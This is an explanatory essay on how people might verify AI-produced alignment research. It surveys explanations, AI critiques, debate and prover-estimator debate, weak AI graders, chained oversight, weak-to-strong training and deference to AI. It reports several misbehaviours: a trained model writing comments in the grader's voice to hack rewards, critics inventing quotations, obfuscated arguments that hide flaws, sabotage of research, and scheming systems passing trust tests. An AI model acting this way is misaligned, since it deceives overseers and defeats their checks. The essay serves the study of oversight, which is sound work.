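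### Explanations

Supervisors could avoid a long wait if the system could teach them why it makes its choices. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut et al., 2023) tested this in chess with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person.

Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal calculations that corresponded to ideas about how to play. They kept the ideas that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples and that were uncommon in human games. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on these ideas, saw the moves AlphaZero would have played, and tried new positions based on the same ideas.

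All four players chose AlphaZero's moves more often on the new positions. So the best human experts can learn at least some of what a superhuman system has learned, even when nobody can put it into words. But four players is a small group, and practice may explain some of the improvement. Schut and colleagues had also selected ideas that were teachable, so the study doesn't show how much of what AlphaZero learned people could learn too.

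The grandmasters had good reason to treat AlphaZero's moves as correct, because it wins games. Supervisors may not know whether a research system's choices are good. If an explanation leads them to agree with the system more often, they may have learned something, or the system may only have persuaded them. A company could tell the difference by asking supervisors to predict the results of new experiments before and after the explanation. If they get better at predicting what will work, and not just what the system will choose, the explanation has taught them something about research rather than only the system's preferences.

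Mathematicians are already starting to verify proofs before they fully understand them. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told reporters that nobody yet fully understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge admits that he isn't an expert in the parts that Claude worked out. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as saying that his account of those parts, which relies on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He refers readers who doubt his account to the Lean code. Alignment researchers who doubt an explanation usually have no such code to check.

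### Conceptual arguments

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates empirical alignment research, which relies on experiments, from conceptual alignment research, which includes theories about how AI systems might become dangerous and arguments about which safety methods would work. He expects people to find empirical work much easier to evaluate.

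People can check experimental research partly because other researchers can repeat an experiment, and a wrong idea eventually leads to a prediction that fails. Machine learning also has established ways to judge such work, such as comparing a new method with existing ones. Reviewers still disagree, as the NeurIPS reviewing experiments showed, but further experiments can settle some of their disagreements. Carlsmith compares conceptual research with fields such as philosophy and forecasting the distant future, where experts can argue for decades without settling a question.

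In a small example from the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the co-authors agree that the AI agents gave up on good directions too early. They have the same records of what the agents did, but they disagree about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or a habit of getting stuck on an early conclusion. More runs would show how often the behaviour occurs, but they wouldn't settle the dispute unless the co-authors first agreed on what terms like "creativity" and "judgement" mean.

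People can still check parts of a conceptual argument by looking for counterexamples, testing whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and deriving predictions from the argument. A company could also test its reviewers by planting errors in sound arguments and counting how many they find. However, errors that people know how to plant may be easier to find than those made by a system that understands the subject better than the reviewers do.

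Carlsmith suggests that companies automate empirical research first and use it to make conceptual research safer. For example, AI systems could help test whether a model that answers checkable questions honestly and carefully also does so on questions people can't check. Such experiments would need questions whose answers the experimenters know but the model's supervisors don't. The results would be evidence about conceptual research, but people would still have to judge how closely the experiments resemble it.

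### The claim that a successor system is safe

A company that wants to release a new model needs to judge whether it is safe overall. Chen and colleagues tried part of this. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested over 50 sets of data in about 60 hours. The best, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model's alignment score on the Petri tests to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

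People can check that the score rose. To conclude that the new model is safe, they would also have to believe that the ten failures in the test cover the dangerous ones, that the model behaves the same way outside tests, and that later training won't undo the improvement. Chen and colleagues don't claim any of this, and they did not test whether the gains survive long training on other tasks. They did reject training data that made the model more likely to notice it was being tested, because such a model might behave well only during tests.

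Bowkis and colleagues describe three ways that using AI systems to align their successors could fail. First, the AI system could sabotage the research. Second, people and AI systems could work honestly and find no solution, in which case the company would know it had failed. Third, the research could look convincing but contain errors that nobody notices, so the company releases a dangerous system believing it is safe.

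Better verification would help turn the third case into the second. One serious test failure disproves the claim that a system is safe, but when a system passes every test, people have to decide whether the tests were good enough. Nguyen and Africa made the same kind of judgement about the agents' papers, but they could consult their own finished research, and nobody has an example of a safe superhuman system.

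### The results that check taste can also train it

Developers could also train an AI system on many of the results that people could use to check its taste. Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that if people can verify solutions to a task, they can build a training environment for it. Held-out scores, experimental outcomes and wins in paired trials can all serve as rewards. Where there are no such results, people have no reliable basis for either rewarding the system's taste or checking it.

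This gives people an advantage, since AI systems should acquire superhuman taste first where people can most easily confirm it. However, an outcome is no longer a fair test of a system that has trained on it. Suppose a field has 150 finished pairs of projects. If the company keeps all of them for testing, it can detect a win rate of 60%. If it trains on 100 and tests on the other 50, it can reliably detect only a win rate of about 67% or higher. A company in a race would be tempted to use most of the results for training, especially in alignment research, where few projects end in a clear result.

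Even a fair test on short experiments wouldn't show whether the system's taste carries over to research whose value takes years to become clear. People could measure this only in areas where long-term results already exist. Elsewhere, a system whose taste doesn't carry over could do as well as one whose taste does on every test people can run.

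## Can people rely on AI systems to judge research for them?

Supervisors who can't judge an AI system's research could ask other AI systems to help. In most proposals for scalable oversight, AI systems criticise the work, argue about it or grade it. The supervisor then answers an easier question than whether the research is good, but still has to get that question right alone.

### Summaries and critiques

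The simplest way an AI system can help a supervisor is by summarizing research. If it condenses a 200-page report to two pages, she has less to read, and she can check a few of the summary's statements against the report. But if the summary doesn't mention that a comparison is missing or that a run failed, she won't notice unless she reads the report or already knows what it should contain.

A critique directs the supervisor to a particular fault. Suppose a second AI system reads the report and objects that some of the test questions also appear in the training data. The supervisor then only has to compare the two files to confirm the fault. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes two earlier studies of such critiques. Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that AI critiques helped people spot flaws in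 summaries and code, although the critics also reported problems that didn't exist. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models write work that is harder to criticise but are better critics.

Elasky and colleagues then tested when a critique helps a weaker judge. One AI model answered a question, another copy of it agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was right. The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, all with known answers. In a comparison setup called consultancy, the weaker model heard only from the model that wrote the answer.

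Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 14 to 16 points out of 100 in three of the five pairs of models, or by 7 in one pair with a simpler prompt. The score gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones. Most of the gain came from judges accepting wrong answers less often. Letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit.

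In the other two pairs, the critic didn't help because it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken. The judge treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself and repeated it. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs, and the pairs that gained were also the most capable.

A human supervisor's habit of checking matters more than an AI critic's skill. If the critic says that a program fails on a certain input, she can run the program on that input. But if it says that a research direction will stall because the effect disappears in larger models, the only way to check may be to run the project itself. If she accepts the objection because the critic is usually right, she is deferring to the critic.

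### Debate before a human judge

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. One system writes a large change to a program, and a second system claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that relies on a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge looks up the version number and can tell which system is right without understanding the program.

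Early experiments often used questions about a long text that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy in this setting. Khan and colleagues also found that optimising debaters for persuasiveness made judges more accurate. But the advantage shrank when judges could read the text, so some of the gain came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weak AI judges with stronger debaters on tasks including mathematics, coding and logic. They found smaller gains over consultancy, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. A research supervisor can usually read the whole report, so her position is closer to that of judges who had no text hidden from them.

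*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial with human judges. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. The 507 judges, who weren't experts in the subjects, chose a statement before and after reading the debate. By design, about half of them started with a false general belief about the topic.

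| What people judged from | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, with a group's votes pooled | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after a debate is unlikely to be due to chance, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. With roughly 100 people in each condition, the true figure could be ten points higher or lower. The people who heard only one side also started ten points ahead, so they had fewer mistakes to correct.

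Pooling votes helped, which suggests that some of the judges' errors were independent. Discussing the debate in small groups didn't improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion, 62.2% after). People who were at least 75% sure after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone who read one, so a supervisor could act only on the verdicts she feels sure of.

AI judges gave mixed results on the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be due to chance. Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model could therefore lose the benefit of the debate.

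None of these experiments tested research taste. Every question had a known answer, and nobody had to choose between research directions. The closest evidence is the study by Baig and colleagues, in which human safety researchers agreed more often after discussing proposals, but agreeing doesn't mean they were right. A debate could help a supervisor choose between two proposals by bringing out facts, such as an experiment that failed three weeks ago. She would still have to weigh those facts and predict which project will succeed, and experts are bad at making such predictions.

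### When neither side can find the flaw

Debate works only if the honest side can find the flaw in a dishonest argument and show it to the judge. In *Debate update*, a 2020 report on debates between people, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

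Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, but it is the product of two large primes. Her opponent, Bob, can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal the factors. Alice sorts the possible factors into ten groups and claims that each group contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which without factoring the number, which isn't feasible at that size. He picks a group, Alice divides it into ten smaller ones, and they continue until the judge can check a single case. Alice will probably win, because that case is unlikely to contain a factor.

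Something similar could happen with safety research. An AI system might use a thousand claims about how models learn to argue that a training method can't produce a deceptive model. A second system might have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong but be unable to say which claim is false. The judge would check the claims one by one and find no error.

Requiring the first system to write everything out for people wouldn't necessarily help. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument can be short in a form that an AI system can check, but too long for the system to produce in a form that people can check.

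Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of debate, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true.
3. Alice picks a claim for which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in turn.
4. At the last step, a person judges a small piece of the argument directly.

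Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error, and only if she was right about its direction. In the prime-number example, suppose exactly one of the ten groups contains a factor. Bob can say that one group does, and that each has a 10% chance of being the one. This already implies that Alice's overall claim is false. If she picks a group, it probably contains no factor, so Bob's estimate is only ten percentage points off. If she uses the same trick in the next round, the error falls to one percentage point. She gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw, because she can't find it either.

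Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win this game if her argument breaks down into parts she can answer and is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the whole. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with comparable computing power, even if the prover's argument isn't stable.

Their example of a stable argument is the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong for the claim to fail, so if each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. A chain of 50 steps that must all hold is much less stable, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 50% chance that the conclusion fails. The honest prover may lose with such an argument even if the argument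 is correct, so the method rejects some good research to avoid accepting bad research.

The result is a theorem about idealised debaters, and nobody has shown that training would produce an estimator this good. The proof also allows Bob eight times as much computing power for each extra claim Alice makes per round, so she can break an argument into only a few parts at a time. The current version, dated July 2026, corrects an error in the original proof's definition of stability.

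This suits arguments that break down into small pieces, which the person at the end still has to judge correctly. If an AI system favours a research direction on a hunch it can't explain, there may be no smaller claims for her to check.

### A weaker AI as the grader

People can't judge every answer a system gives during training, so developers often use an AI model as the grader. The grader is likely to be weaker than the system in training, because developers can use an existing model to grade its successor. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied what happens to the grades. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the grader's mistakes, and in RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) a model learns from another model's grades.

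Researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, while a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, graded the solutions without seeing the answer key. The solutions improved at first, but then their accuracy fell while the grades kept rising. The model had learned to write comments in the grader's voice, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The grader's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

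In a second version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, and got a higher reward when the grader rejected a solution. The grader stayed reliable for much longer. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the model trained on the real answer key. By the formula Wen and colleagues used, the critic closed (74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak. This matters more than the higher peak because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

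The critic also learned to exploit the grader. Without a length limit, it won almost every time by writing long critiques. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this, but left less room to explain a subtle error. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the grader further, the critic invented quotations and the grader often believed them. Letting the solver reply recovered much of the lost accuracy. In another test, they used the answer key to reward a critic for convincing the grader of the truth, and it improved only slowly. A true argument may therefore lose to a more persuasive false one if the grader is weak enough.

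Weak judges may do better when the models they judge cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. The weakest AI judge did 6.3% better on average with this method than with debate, while stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. Two cooperating models that share a mistake can also agree on it with nobody objecting, a risk that debate tries to avoid.

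Kenton and colleagues had the answer key, so they could see the grader fail. In research without an answer key, rising grades would look like progress even if the grader were failing. A supervisor would have to judge a sample of the work herself to find out whether the grades still reflect its quality. AI judges in earlier tests already approved too many proposals and favoured obvious experiments.

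### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

A trusted model can check a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. This is meant to keep each grader from being too much weaker than the model it judges. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 oversees Agent-4 in this way and fails. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often such a chain would succeed.

Researchers had AI models of different abilities play four games in which an overseer faces a system trying to get past it. They rated each model's skill at each game using Elo, the chess rating system. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten points out of eleven. The researchers then fitted lines relating skill at each game to general ability, and calculated the overseer's chances if it started 400 points behind in general ability and used the best number of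 oversight steps.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge who picks a side at random succeeds 50% of the time, while random play almost never works in the other games. Success rates fall further as the gap widens, except in debate, where they level off at about 50%. Encouragingly, more capable judges in debate were harder to mislead, while more capable debaters were hardly better at misleading them.

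More steps make each one easier, but all of them have to succeed. Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and the game gives an overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent. Engels and colleagues' formula gives the chance of success at each step:

chance per step = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((800 ÷ number of steps − 400) ÷ 400))

| Steps | Chance per step | Chance that every step succeeds |
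|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Even with four steps, the best number in this case, the chain fails two times out of three. Supervising research may be easier or harder than these games. Engels and colleagues told the models to pretend to be dishonest, no people took part, and the games had clear winners. The formula also assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently. If every model learned the same blind spot from the one before it, the steps could fail together, and a person would need a way to check the last model without relying on the others.

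### Training a strong model on weak supervision

Developers could also train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgements without expecting it to copy them exactly. The strong model may already have learned to recognise good work, so the labels only need to prompt it to use that skill. In 2023, Burns and colleagues showed that a strong model trained by a weak one can outperform its teacher. The weak-to-strong project by Wen and colleagues builds on this idea.

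Whether the method works depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 research proposals as good or bad and gets 300 wrong. If the errors are random, real quality is the pattern that best explains the labels, and the student may learn to recognise it. If the teacher gets most of the 300 wrong because it prefers proposals with a lot of mathematics, the student will match the labels better by sharing this preference, so it will learn the preference too.

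Wen and colleagues could tell whether the student had outperformed its teacher because they had the correct answers. When the teacher is a group of human experts and the task is choosing research directions, a student that disagrees with the experts may have better taste or may have learned something wrong. The experts need evidence other than their own opinion to know which, and more labels from them won't provide it.

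### Acting on judgement that people can't check

If no form of help lets people judge the research, they can either refuse to use it or defer to the AI system. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, posted in February 2026 by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, makes a case for deferring. Deferring here means letting AI systems do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors, dealing with outside threats and making strategic decisions.

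Redwood Research says that deferring to AI systems in a rush would carry huge risks and that buying more time would be much better. Its argument applies to companies that can't get that time. Refusing to rely on AI systems becomes harder as they get more capable, since rivals that rely on them will move faster. At some point, people who insist on checking everything may manage the danger worse than the systems would.

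Redwood Research argues for deferring early, to systems only slightly above the minimum ability needed for the work, because weaker systems are less likely to be scheming and are easier for people to oversee. They would already work very fast, perhaps more than 30 times as fast as people. Their judgement only has to match that of top human safety researchers, who disagree a great deal with each other. If the first systems are good enough, they could improve the alignment and judgement of the next ones. Redwood Research calls the range of starting points that are good enough for this the "Basin of Good Deference" and says it is unclear how easy it would be to reach.

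A company could also defer on some tasks and not others. For example, AI systems could do the alignment research while people still made the strategic choices.

To decide whether to defer, the company would judge the system by its behaviour on test tasks instead of judging every piece of work. Redwood Research suggests several kinds of test, and each still requires some judgement from people:

| Test | How it works | What people still have to judge |
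|---|---|---|
| Another field | The system starts from an early stage of a field that people know well, such as string theory, without seeing the later work | Whether success there carries over to alignment research |
| Trial work | The system does small parts of the real research | Whether the work is good |
| Exam | The system answers narrow conceptual questions that people have already studied | Whether their own answers are right |
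| Unpublished research | The system tries to reproduce or improve on findings that were never in its training data | Whether the findings are sound |
| Trap | The system gets an easy chance to reach a goal by forbidden means | Whether it realised this was a test |
| Forecasting | The system predicts events it hasn't trained on | Whether skill at forecasting carries over to choosing research |

These tests assume that the system isn't scheming. A system trying to look trustworthy could pass many of them. Redwood Research treats scheming as a separate problem that developers have to solve first.

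### Who can evaluate the evidence?

The main objection to deference is that people who can't judge the research still have to judge the evidence that the system is good at it. Forecasts and track records of past choices have results that anyone can count, but the other tests rely on people to recognise good answers. Redwood Research accepts that human judgement of the system's work "might generally be poor", and that in philosophy and similar fields, more effort may not make answers much more accurate. Repeatedly adjusting a system to do better on such tests could teach it to agree with its examiners even when they are wrong.

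The amount of work to check adds to the difficulty. A system that works 50 times as fast as a person for two months does more than eight years of work. If checking a project takes nearly as long as doing it, people would need years to grade a single two-month test. Redwood Research calls this the main difficulty in at least some of the fields that matter.

In response, it proposes measuring how much the system's performance depends on the quality of its supervision. Suppose a company trains one copy of a system under first-year students, a second under recent PhDs and a third under leading experts, and then has the experts grade all three. If the first copy does much worse, the training method needs good supervisors, and its results will probably suffer on research that even the experts can't judge. If all three do equally well, the company has some reason to hope that the method will keep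 working beyond the experts' own ability.

This is a good way to find errors that experts can see and students can't, but it can't reveal errors that the experts share with everyone else. If physicists in 1880 had graded three systems trained like this, they would not have marked down answers that assumed the aether existed. The company would also be extending a trend from research that experts can grade to research that nobody can, and it would have to decide how far to trust that extrapolation.

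The problem is smaller if people defer to AI systems early, because they would be testing a system about as good as they are. The AI systems would then judge their own successors. So the objection is weaker for a company that hands over judgment while its examiners can still follow the system's work than for one that waits until the system is far better than they are.

AI systems may not reach human level at everything at once. Redwood Research worries that a system with good enough judgement to take over safety research might already be far beyond people in other ways. One recent sign of this is OpenAI's disclosure, discussed in a November 2026 post on the Redwood Research blog, that its Astra model consistently does worse on safety and alignment tasks than on capabilities tasks. If that pattern continues, AI judgement will become trustworthy last in safety research, where people most need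 to rely on it.

Geoffrey Irving helped to invent debate and worked on the prover–estimator method. In a June 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Reed, 2026), he said that the AI companies' plans for controlling systems smarter than people could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects a "phase shift" as models pass human intelligence, which would make results from weaker models a less reliable guide to stronger ones.
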